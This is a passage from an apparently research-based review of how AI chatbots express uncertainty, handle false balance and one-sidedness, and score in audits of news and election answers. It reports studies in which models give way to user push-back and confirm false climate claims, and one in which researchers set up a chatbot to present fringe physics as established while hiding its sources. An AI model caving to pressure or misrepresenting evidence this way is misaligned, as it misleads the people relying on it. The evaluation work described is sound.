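| Hedge on the three days only | 0 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

The general disclaimer would also score 0.65 if the judge rated each claim by its own sentence. The score penalizes needless and missing hedges equally, although a missing hedge is far more dangerous for the baby.

To score a model on a set of questions, researchers group its answers by confidence and give each group equal weight. Otherwise a model that was confident about nearly everything could score well by never hedging. With this weighting, a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, which Yona, Aharoni and Geva treat as the baseline for wording that is unrelated to the model's confidence.

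But the baseline is higher for a model that hedges everything. If its wording always suggests a 50% chance, the gap between wording and confidence is never more than 0.5 and averages 0.25 over the full range of confidence. The model therefore scores about 0.75 even though its wording doesn't distinguish one answer from another. Scores between 0.5 and 0.75 are hard to interpret unless researchers also report whether decisiveness rises with confidence.

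Most published scores fall in or below that range. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) found that GPT-4 and four other models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt, because they did not hedge at all. Asking them to hedge raised the best score to 0.70, but the hedges were only weakly related to the models' confidence. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on ten sets of questions in *MetaFaith*. Average scores were 0.36 to 0.54 with ordinary prompts and 0.50 to 0.62 with the best simple request for hedging. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across question sets was below 0.25.

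*MetaFaith* also tested three methods for improving calibration, and two of them lowered faithfulness scores from 0.51–0.62 to below 0.30. A developer who improves calibration therefore cannot assume that the wording will improve too. The scores are imprecise, since the judge's ratings of decisiveness had a correlation of only about 0.67 with people's ratings.

### Training models to hedge faithfully

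Training works better than prompting. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes training small open models to attach a confidence number to every sentence. The training rewarded numbers that matched the consistency of the model's repeated answers. It gave extra weight to good responses when the model had also correctly predicted how well its numbers would match. Another model then rewrote each answer, replacing the numbers with suitable hedges.

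| Model | Before training | After training, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5, with a special prompt | 0.61 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a special prompt | 0.70 | – |

These scores use a revised average that covers only the range of confidence each model shows. Both small models outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which OpenAI and Google have since replaced. Hedging on every answer probably doesn't explain the gains, because the trained models' stated confidence matched their consistency about equally well on doubtful and near-certain answers. Their accuracy did not fall. In the same comparison, an earlier training method from *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) scored only 0.67 with Qwen3 and reduced its accuracy from 55% to 38%.

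Liu and colleagues asked people to rate how natural, helpful and varied the hedges were, and the raters strongly preferred them to the earlier method's hedges. These ratings don't show whether readers became better at spotting wrong answers. Faithful hedges also cannot flag the errors that a model makes consistently.

People who read the long working that reasoning models write before they answer may also mistake a habit of style for doubt. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary models with versions trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning. On graduate-level questions, this training added hesitation and self-correction to Llama's text and lowered its decisiveness from 0.80 to 0.46, while one measure of the model's internal confidence rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89.

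The result also depends on how researchers measure confidence. Gani and colleagues applied three measures to the same text. Across whole pieces of reasoning, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence based on token probabilities, but only at 0.10 with confidence based on repeated sampling. If the measures disagree this much, a model may have no single level of confidence for its words to match, and its wording can then be faithful only to a particular measure.

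### Hedging in long answers

Long answers are harder to compare because models include different facts. Asked to introduce a film, one model may express doubt about the running time while another leaves it out. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by naming the facts each answer must cover, such as a film's director, release date and awards. The benchmark has about 4,000 questions that call for long answers, on people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases, and more than 20,000 short questions that each ask for one of the same facts.

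The researchers first put each short question to the model five times. If all five answers were wrong, they counted the fact as unknown to the model. They then requested the long answer, with an instruction to express uncertainty about anything the model was unsure of, and used GPT-4o to label each fact as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Four of the ten models show the pattern:

| Model | Unknown facts marked uncertain | "Uncertain" labels that fell on unknown facts | Known facts stated correctly |
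|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.0% | 13.8% | 87.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0% | 8.3% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.8% | 29.2% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 4.0% | 57.8% | 79.9% |

GPT-4 hedged on more of the unknown facts than any other model, but it still gave no hedge for 94% of them. About 86% of its hedges were on facts that it got right at least once in the five attempts.

The figures for misplaced hedges probably make the models look worse than they are. If a model has a 20% chance of getting a fact right each time, it has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts, since 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.67. After one success, UNCLE counts the fact as known and a hedge on it as misplaced, even though the model usually gets it wrong. The low figures for unknown facts do not have this problem, because a model that fails five times in a row rarely knows the answer. All ten models date from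 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better.

Models hedged more readily in short answers than in long ones. Yang and colleagues also found that training on long answers improved hedging in short ones, but training on short answers did not help with long ones. A good score on one-line questions is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will hedge well in the several paragraphs it typically writes.

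### How people read the same phrase

The probability people assign to a phrase depends on the event it describes. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes experiments in which people gave the same phrase a higher probability when it referred to a common event than to a rare one. When the events were equally common, people gave the phrase a higher probability if the consequences were severe. A parent may therefore read "a chance of paralysis" as more likely than "a chance of a rash", even if the chatbot produced both phrases at the same level of confidence. A judge that gives every "chance" the same decisiveness will miss this difference in how people read the phrase.

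Language models also interpret expressions of uncertainty somewhat differently from people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 models by asking them to assign probabilities to 11 expressions. The models ranked the expressions in much the same order as people do, but tended to assign higher probabilities. Estimates for "possible" varied most between models, and people also disagree about it. If a model uses "likely" for claims it would put at 80% and readers take the word to mean 70%, they will be a little too doubtful, even though the model used the word consistently with its own interpretation.

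The language of the conversation also affects how often a model hedges and how much people rely on hedged answers. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, instructed GPT-4o to include an expression of certainty or doubt in its answers. It used weak expressions such as "I think" in 59% of its Japanese answers and about 4% of its English ones. When shown trivia questions, 45 people who spoke both languages were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English.

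The researchers conclude that hedges signal less doubt in a language where they are routine. Their result fits that explanation but does not establish it. The same people were also more willing to rely on confidently worded answers in Japanese, so they may simply have trusted the AI more in that language.

### Do hedges change what people do?

In a simple game described in *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), hedges had a very large effect on whether people relied on an AI. The 25 participants saw questions about the capitals of little-known countries, along with the opening words of the AI's answer, and decided whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer later. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time after openings such as "I'm certain it's", and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time after openings such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

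Readers also relied on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time. They took an answer without a hedge to be as certain as one that declared its certainty. This matters because the models tested expressed certainty or doubt in only about 5% of their answers to ordinary prompts.

The game almost certainly exaggerates how often people would check. Participants saw the hedge but not the answer, so they had little else to go on, and looking something up "later" took no effort. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a much smaller effect in an experiment where people made decisions with an AI's advice. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's confidence in their decisions averaged about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Adding an explanation of the uncertainty made no difference.

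Misleading confidence can also hurt people's later decisions. In another version of the game, people answered 50 questions, learned after each one whether they had chosen well, and lost a point whenever they relied on a wrong answer. For one group, the AI sounded sure of five wrong answers in the first 20 questions. This group continued to score lower in later rounds, when the AI's wording was reliable again. Participants may have stopped believing the AI when it sounded certain, which would make its confident wording less useful even once it was accurate.

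### More hedges or fewer?

Zhou and colleagues want models to express doubt more often. Their strongest evidence is that readers treat plain statements as certain and check the hedged ones. Yona and colleagues object that if a model hedges everything, readers can't tell which answers to doubt, even if the hedges match the model's overall error rate. Two findings support their view. In UNCLE, most of GPT-4's hedges were on facts it could get right, and in Liao and Sundar's experiment, a permanent warning icon did not reduce trust.

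Hedges help readers find errors more when they are concentrated on wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. If it hedges 900 answers, including 48 of the wrong ones, a hedged answer has a 5.3% chance of being wrong, barely above the overall rate of 5%. If it hedges only 100 answers, including 40 of the wrong ones, a hedged answer has a 40% chance of being wrong and an unhedged one about 1%. The selective approach leaves 10 errors unhedged instead of 2, but readers who check every hedged answer would find 40 errors in 100 answers, rather than 48 in 900.

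Both positions favor more hedging than current models provide, though Yona and colleagues want it only if it is faithful. They differ over whether poorly aimed hedges are better than none. When checking is easy and errors are dangerous, as with the honey, even a crude warning may help a parent. It helps less if people learn to ignore hedges because they are rarely justified. The experiments described here cannot show how quickly that happens, because participants saw at most about a hundred answers and knew that the AI's reliability was in question.

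Developers may have a commercial reason to avoid hedges of either kind. Zhou and colleagues examined the human ratings that companies use to train models and found that raters were biased against answers expressing uncertainty. Yona and colleagues accept that constant hedging would annoy users and could look like incompetence. They propose attaching the doubt to a single date or line of code and leaving the rest of the answer without hedges.

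## Testing for false balance and one-sided answers

False balance can make a settled question look open even when the answer contains no hedges or false statements. For example, "Some paediatricians consider honey harmless for infants" is true if only a few do, but it suggests that paediatricians are divided. The opposite fault is to present only one side of a question on which informed people disagree. In both cases, the weight the answer gives each view does not match the weight the view deserves.

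### Balance in newspapers

The idea of false balance comes from research on journalism. Reporters covering a political dispute try to give both sides roughly equal attention. Many do the same with science, partly because they lack the time or expertise to check a claim and can quote an opponent instead. When nearly all scientists agree, this can make a few dissenters look like half the field.

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, measured how often this happened in four leading American newspapers. They sampled 636 of the 3,543 news stories on global warming that the papers printed between 1988 and 2002. Of these, 340 dealt with whether human activity contributes to the warming:

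| How the story treated the human contribution | Share of stories |
|---|---|
| Presented only the view that humans contribute | 5.9% |
| Presented both sides but emphasised that humans contribute | 35.3% |
| Gave both sides roughly equal attention | 52.6% |
| Presented both sides but emphasised the doubts | 6.2% |

Boykoff and Boykoff relied mainly on reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, for the scientific consensus. They considered the second kind of story closest to that consensus. In every year from 1990 on, the newspapers printed significantly more balanced stories than the consensus warranted.

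The paper also coded how the stories covered decisions about what to do, and treated immediate, mandatory action as the consensus view. *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that journalists misrepresented the science, but objects that the earlier paper mixes what the science says with what ought to be done. The objection seems right, because someone can accept that humans are warming the planet and still oppose a particular law, so a story that gives both sides of the law isn't falsely balanced.

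False balance in the press also changed over time. According to Discover's *Why Was U.S. Science Scared to Challenge ExxonMobil?*, Maxwell Boykoff later found that balanced coverage had declined so far by 2005 and 2006 that the newspapers' coverage no longer differed significantly from the scientific consensus. A measurement of false balance in chatbots could go out of date even faster.

### How two-sided presentation affects readers

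Counting the stories newspapers printed doesn't show what readers concluded from them. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested readers' conclusions in experiments where every participant could see exactly how the experts were split.

The first three experiments used film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had given a film a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated its overall score from 0 to 100. Five of the films had won wide praise and five had divided the critics. Some participants saw only the counts. Others also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, and knew that Koehler had picked the two extremes.

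People who read the opposing excerpts distinguished less sharply between the acclaimed and mediocre films. The effect was 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations in the first two experiments and 0.59 in the third, where participants had to rate each excerpt and so could not skip it. In the third experiment, the average estimate for acclaimed films was 84 with the opposing excerpts and 89 without them. The average for mediocre films was about 54 either way.

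The fourth experiment was closer to news coverage. Each of 393 people saw one statement on which a panel of leading economists had voted, along with the result:

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US median wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
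| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Some participants also read a comment from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed. For the first two statements, they perceived much less agreement among the economists than participants who saw only the percentages, and were less inclined to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. For the two divisive statements, the comments made little difference. The result was weaker on one of the three measures of perceived agreement, where Koehler asked how many of 20 further economists would agree. On that measure, the comments did not significantly reduce the difference between the two kinds of statement.

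A chatbot that quotes one expert on each side may therefore mislead people even if it also reports that 93% of experts agree with the first one. However, Koehler did not test scientific topics and chose subjects on which people were unlikely to have strong opinions. The experiments also measured what participants thought the experts believed, which may differ from what the participants themselves came to believe.

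A clear statement of consensus seems to reduce the distortion caused by false balance, though it may not remove it. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes an experiment in which people gave less weight to climate change contrarians after reading a statement that emphasised the broad agreement among experts.

### Measuring the balance of an answer

To measure false balance in a chatbot's answer, researchers need a precise question, a defensible estimate of how expert opinion is divided, and a way to code the weight the answer gives each side.

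The question has to separate facts from policy. Whether honey can give babies botulism is a factual question, while whether shops should have to put a warning on every jar is a policy question. The estimate of expert opinion can come from a survey, such as the economists' votes, or from an official assessment of the research. Both involve choices, such as whether a survey on infant botulism should include all doctors or only paediatricians. The percentages in Koehler's table, for example, leave out economists who gave no opinion.

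The simplest measure of weight is space. Suppose that experts divide 97 to 3 and that an answer gives each side half of its words. The majority view has the support of 97% of the experts but gets 50% of the space, so the shares are off by

|50 − 97| = 47 percentage points.

The space an answer gives a view is easy to count but is a crude proxy for endorsement. Half of an answer may explain why a minority view is wrong, which is often what a parent who has heard the view needs. Another answer may be almost entirely about the majority view and still end with "but the debate is far from over". Order also matters. Koehler's participants were more willing to let the economists' opinion guide policy when the comment from the economist who agreed came first (3.25 on a five-point scale) than when it came second (2.87), although the comments were the same.

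Researchers can get closer to the harm by asking people who have read the answer how many of 100 experts hold each view. With invented figures for three answers to the 97-to-3 question, the two measures compare as follows:

| Answer | Majority's share of space | Readers' estimate of the majority | Error by space | Error by readers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the space for each side, without comment | 50% | 60% | 47 points | 37 points |
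| Half the space for the minority view, to rebut it | 50% | 95% | 47 points | 2 points |
| Nearly all for the majority, then "the debate is far from over" | 90% | 70% | 7 points | 27 points |

Judged by space, the third answer is much the best, though it misleads readers far more than the second.

Recruiting readers is expensive, so many researchers use a second model as judge. They then have to tell the judge to distinguish reporting a view from endorsing it. A simple coding scheme can also group very different answers together. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with users, uses a judge that labels an answer "neutral" if it avoids a clear stance, provides both sides or does not commit. This label covers a fair account of an open question, false balance on a settled one, and a refusal to answer.

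### Do sceptical users get false balance?

Models often tell people what they seem to want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy. This could lead a model to present climate science as one opinion among several when a user doubts it. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested for this effect in three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution.

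Some prompts asked about established facts, which the model should state clearly. Others asserted a common myth, which it should correct. Cheon wrote each prompt in five wordings and added a remark in which the user expressed concern, mild scepticism, strong scepticism or no opinion. The study reports 135,000 replies, although its counts of models, topics and conditions multiply to 202,500.

A judge model scored each reply for false balance from 0 to 3. Cheon also counted phrases that asserted the consensus, phrases that hedged, and phrases that set two sides against each other. Finally, a judge compared pairs of replies to the same question and picked the one that asserted the consensus more strongly.

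The judge's scores for false balance stayed near zero however sceptical the user was. In Llama's replies on climate, neither hedging nor two-sided phrases increased significantly with scepticism. Llama instead became more assertive. Its rate of consensus phrases rose from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185 with a strongly sceptical one, and the judge found the reply to the sceptic firmer in 63.6% of pairs. Qwen's rate of consensus phrases rose by 0.054 and Mistral's by only 0.002. Users who expressed concern about the climate got much the same replies as neutral users, so the change was a response to scepticism in particular.

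Cheon also found failures. When a strongly sceptical user repeated a myth about vaccines, Llama's rate of consensus phrases fell by 0.050, whereas it had risen by 0.133 for climate myths. Cheon also ran conversations in which the user grew more sceptical over five turns and ended with conspiracy theories. Llama's average assertiveness score fell only slightly, from 2.63 to 2.54, but its score for statements of fact fell by 0.38 while its score for corrections of myths rose by 0.50. A test with a single question, or one that reported only the average, would not have detected the drop for statements of fact.

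Cheon also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to test whether the models had registered the user's scepticism. The classifiers separated sceptical prompts from neutral ones perfectly in Llama and Qwen, but with only 72% accuracy in Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral stayed steady because it barely registered the scepticism. Mistral did start to react over five turns of pressure, which fits that explanation, but the long conversations used few questions.

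The finding on false balance should be treated with some caution. A reply can make a settled question look open without using any of the phrases Cheon counted, and Cheon admits that the judge's scale was too coarse to detect small shifts. The three models are also much smaller than those behind commercial chatbots. The study gives good reason not to assume that sceptics get false balance, but it can't establish how often users of the leading products get it.

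### Arguing with a correct answer

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London (UCL) published *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report with a less reassuring result. It covered up to 33 leading models, nine sets of climate and environmental data, and 13 languages (Das, *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, 2026). The researchers challenged correct answers from 15 of the models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and then with fabricated evidence (Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right*, 2026).

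Every model gave way to pressure, and accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten did so at the first disagreement, so a user doesn't need a clever argument to get a wrong answer. If the loss of accuracy followed the same pattern, simple disagreement accounted for about 25 to 28 points, and the claims of expertise and false evidence together accounted for only another 6 or 7. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, writes that every model confirmed false statements, such as that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. But Global Issues attributes this failure to only some of the models, and a fall of 35 points from a high starting level would leave more than half of the answers correct.

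The results from UNESCO and UCL seem to contradict Cheon's, but the tests differed. In Cheon's single-question tests, the user expressed doubt before the model answered, while in the UNESCO and UCL tests, the user rejected an answer the model had already given. Cheon's five-turn conversations are the closer comparison. Llama's statements of fact weakened in them, which is consistent with the UNESCO and UCL results.

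A model that abandons a correct answer may adopt the user's false claim entirely, and a test that looks only for two-sided answers would miss this. Tests on settled questions therefore need to record separately whether the model keeps its answer, says that experts disagree, or adopts the false claim. The drop in accuracy does not distinguish the last two, which may do different amounts of harm, because a reader who wrongly thinks that experts are divided might still look for more information.

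Models can also misjudge the balance of evidence when nobody is pressing them. The best models correctly answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style climate questions, but only 71% to 77% of questions about whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim. A model that misreads research in this way may give a view too much weight as a result.

### One-sided answers to open questions

When experts or the public are divided, a confident answer for one side misleads readers in the opposite direction from false balance. This resembles the use of unrepresentative sources, one of the deficiencies of careless speech, but it can also happen when a model selects one-sidedly from varied sources.

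*DeepTRACE*, an audit published in 2025 by Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, measured one-sidedness in AI search engines and "deep research" tools, which search the web at length before writing a report. The researchers asked these systems about debated subjects, split each answer into statements and used a model to label each statement as for or against. They counted an answer as one-sided if its statements supported only one position, and as overconfident if it was also written in a very confident tone. The search engines often gave one-sided, overconfident answers. The deep research tools were less overconfident but still highly one-sided, so searching for longer did not by itself make answers more balanced.

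This way of counting fails any answer that omits a side but ignores how much weight each side gets, so an answer with ten arguments for one side and a single weak one for the other would pass. It also works only for open questions, because it would mark a correct answer to "Can babies eat honey?" as one-sided. The audit therefore depends on its choice of questions as much as a test for false balance does. The wording of each question also matters. Someone who asks for the reasons to ban school uniforms has requested one side, so leaving out the other is a fault only if they wanted to know whether a ban is a good idea.

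One-sided answers can be deliberate. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) made two versions of ChatGPT that presented fringe physics as established. For each version, they uploaded ten papers from viXra, an online archive of alternative science, without retraining the underlying model, GPT-5.1. They instructed the chatbot to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to the archive. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and the instructions took a few more.

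Two physicists marked the answers out of 10. For the question of whether gravitational waves exist, they gave 7 and 9 to the standard answer, which described the waves as ripples in spacetime that experiments have confirmed. They gave 1 and 0 to the altered answer, which also said the waves exist but denied that they are ripples in spacetime. Collins and colleagues think the altered answers would convince non-specialists, but they did not test this with any.

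The physicists agreed less about whether a deeper law explains the fine-structure constant, the number that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. This question is still open, and their own answer was that nobody knows yet. The standard version answered that the constant is unexplained but likely derivable from a deeper theory. One physicist scored this answer 10 and the other 6. Experts can agree that an answer about settled science is badly wrong but still disagree over how much confidence is justified on an open question, so one-sidedness is harder to score than false balance.

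### Developers' tests of even-handedness

AI companies have published tests for political bias, which give higher scores to models that treat opposing views alike. For *Measuring political bias in Claude*, published in November 2025, Anthropic gave each model 1,350 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair were the same but took opposing political positions, such as writing in favor of a policy and writing against it. A second model judged whether the two responses were equally helpful and well argued. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The companies have since replaced most of these models.

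A model can get a high score and still give individual users one-sided answers. For example, a model that writes an excellent one-sided essay for each political camp treats the camps equally, but each reader sees only one essay. Anthropic separately measured how often models acknowledged opposing views, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so in only 46% of cases.

OpenAI's test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) comes closer to measuring individual answers. It uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from neutral to strongly partisan. A judge model checks the answers for five faults, including covering only one perspective where several are legitimate. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in everyday use showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics, so it doesn't measure how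 often people who ask political questions get biased answers.

### Could rewarding balance cause false balance?

A test that compares a model's answers to paired prompts from opposing political sides could reward false balance if it includes factual questions on which the sides disagree. Suppose one prompt asks for the evidence that humans are warming the planet and the other asks for the evidence that they are not. An accurate model would write a strong answer to the first and explain in the second that the evidence is lacking. A judge that compared only helpfulness and strength of argument would mark the model down for this difference. Training a model to do well on such pairs would teach it to argue equally well for a falsehood.

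Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, may be an example of false balance. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that the climate scientist Andrew Dessler found the chatbot's third version promoting fringe climate views that earlier versions had not promoted. When a reporter asked about the change, Grok replied that xAI had tried to make it "politically neutral", which could amplify minority views. But a chatbot's explanation of why its developer changed it is unreliable, so the reply is poor evidence of the cause. A better test would be to train the same model with and without a reward for political balance, then ask both versions about settled questions.

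Benchmarks can avoid the problem by scoring facts and policy separately. EcoEval, by Lechtenboerger, Pataranutaporn and Maes, tests whether models give accurate climate information and correct users' misconceptions. It scores the balance of their views on climate policy on a separate scale. A model can then do well by being firm about the cause of global warming and even-handed about carbon taxes.

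Researchers could adapt Koehler's design to detect both false balance and one-sidedness with one measure. They could ask a chatbot some questions on which 95% of experts agree and others on which 50% do, then have readers estimate the level of agreement from the answers alone. If the chatbot balanced every answer, readers might estimate 60% for both kinds of question. If it always took a side, they might estimate 90% for both. In each case the difference between the two estimates would be zero, when it should be 45 points. A developer could not improve this score just by making every answer more balanced or every answer firmer.

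### Who decides which questions are settled?

All of these tests depend on a prior judgment about which questions are open. Under Anthropic's guidelines, for example, Claude should represent multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, so someone has to decide which questions lack it. At present, developers make that decision for their products and researchers for their tests.

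Some people reject the usual authorities altogether. *AI models and their “knowledge” of climate change* (2026), an essay on the climatologist Judith Curry's blog, objects to chatbots' deference to mainstream climate science. It argues that neither users nor the market will change this deference, so opponents should look to regulation and to the US government's power as a buyer of AI. If governments used that power, an election could change a model's answers without any new research.

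A test for false balance needs to establish only what experts think now, and a survey can show this even if they later change their minds. The test can therefore allow for a related objection that Collins and colleagues anticipate, that fringe physics might turn out to be right. It is harder to decide whom to survey and what level of agreement counts as settled. At a threshold of 90%, the carbon tax statement in Koehler's study would be settled, but the one on taxi prices, with 86% agreement, would be open. If researchers publish the share of experts who agree on each question, along with the date and the people surveyed, others can apply a different threshold and see whether the ranking of the models changes.

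## Checking the answers of deployed systems

An audit tests the products people use. Researchers choose questions, put them to public chatbots or search engines, save the answers and grade them against sources they trust. DeepTRACE was one such audit. The results can differ from those of tests on the underlying model, because a finished product adds web search, hidden instructions and filters.

### The choices behind an error rate

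An audit made up of direct questions would not reveal whether a chatbot omits warnings that users need but don't ask for. A chatbot asked when babies can eat honey will probably give the right age, but that doesn't show whether it would bring up the risk of honey when asked what to stir into a seven-month-old's porridge. Auditors can draw their questions from real searches, but many of those have no answer that a grader could mark right or wrong. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) started with 307,706 queries and ended with 12,165 (4%) after keeping only yes/no questions that evidence could settle.

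Auditors also have to decide what counts as a fault. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes an audit by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. When Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% of the answers failed.

Whether an answer is graded as correct also depends on the reference the grader uses. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes agreement with a supplied source from factual correctness. An answer copied from an outdated web page agrees with its source but is wrong. The paper also points out that a single right-or-wrong label for a whole answer cannot record how serious an error is.

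### News questions

In December 2024, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity about the news, and its journalists graded 362 answers (Elliott, 2025, *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*). According to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025), 51% of the answers had a significant fault. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors, and 13% of the quotes attributed to BBC articles did not match the article or did not appear in it.

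The BBC and 21 other public broadcasters then carried out a larger audit in 18 countries and 14 languages. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of such broadcasters, published it as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four assistants and asked them to use its own reporting where possible. The questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", came from what audiences search for. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without seeing which assistant had produced them. They classed an inaccuracy as significant if it could materially mislead the reader, and otherwise as minor.

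Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant fault, and 81% had a fault of some size. The rates for each assistant show how much the total depends on which faults count:

| Assistant | Any significant fault | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

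Gemini had by far the highest number of significant faults overall but the fewest in factual accuracy. The accuracy figures exclude misquotations; with those included, all four assistants were between 18% and 22%. Gemini's total was high because its sources often did not support its claims, or it gave no direct source. Poor sourcing makes an answer harder to check, but it does not by itself mislead the reader about the news.

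The grades distinguish significant faults from minor ones, but don't show how easy a fault is to notice. Three assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, a significant error that many readers would have caught. An error in ChatGPT's answer to a question about climate change was much harder to notice. It reported that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events "analyzed" in 2024. Researchers had recorded 219 events but analyzed only 29, so the true share was 86%, not 11%. Journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours, which suggests that many of the faults they found would escape an ordinary reader.

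Minor inaccuracies affected a further 31% of answers, and minor gaps in context also affected 31%. These figures are hard to interpret because the journalists judged that such inaccuracies would not materially mislead anyone.

The share of answers with significant accuracy problems also varied between broadcasters, from 8% to 40%, although the questions were the same. Some journalists may have been stricter, or the assistants may have done worse in some languages, and the audit cannot separate the two. The broadcasters also had an interest in the outcome, because they compete with AI assistants for readers and want more control over how the assistants use their work. Each broadcaster's project team did check the faults its journalists had marked as significant, which should have removed some unfair grades but would not have found errors the journalists missed.

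At the BBC, the share of answers with a significant fault fell from 51% in the first audit to 37% in the second, too large a drop to be chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but with only 362 answers in the first audit and 237 in the second, that difference could easily be chance. The second audit also used free versions of the products, while the first used mostly paid ones, and it was less likely to include fast-moving stories, so the actual change in the assistants may be larger or smaller than these differences. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 results, which came from versions of the products that were by then a year old.

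### Voting in English and Spanish

Election rules are a good subject for an audit because they have official answers and because a small error can make someone lose their vote. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, audited six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit research group. For each of ten US states, they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five loaded ones that contained false or misleading claims. In June 2026, they asked each model every question in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers.

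For the ordinary questions, the researchers first compiled complete answers from official sources. A language model flagged possible faults, and seven analysts then graded each answer:

| Answers to ordinary questions | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Correct at the core but incomplete or unclear | 16% | about 26% |
| Outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 18% |

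The share of these answers that could hurt a voter depends on whether the incomplete answers in the middle row are included. The audit's summary counts only the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12% in English, as ones that could meaningfully mislead voters. But the grading rules define an incomplete answer as one that could lead a voter to miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away. If the analysts followed that definition, the English figure should be 29%, the share of all answers that were not both accurate and complete.

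Some of the errors were subtle. When officials in Arizona cannot verify the signature on a mail ballot, the voter has a few days to confirm it. Five of the six models gave the deadline as five business days after the election, which was the rule under an earlier law, but the rule for 2026 was five calendar days. The election was on Tuesday, November 3, so the correct deadline was Sunday, November 8, while the models' answer implied Tuesday, November 10. A voter who relied on that answer and waited until Monday would have been too late. Meta's Muse Spark made a cruder mistake when it twice gave the election date as November 4, but most voters would have had many chances to correct that.

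The Utah questions confirm that testing with direct questions can miss omissions. Mail ballots there have a field for four identification digits, but officials can count a ballot without them if they verify the signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained that a signature could replace them. A voter who read one of the other five could wrongly conclude that a ballot without the digits would not be counted.

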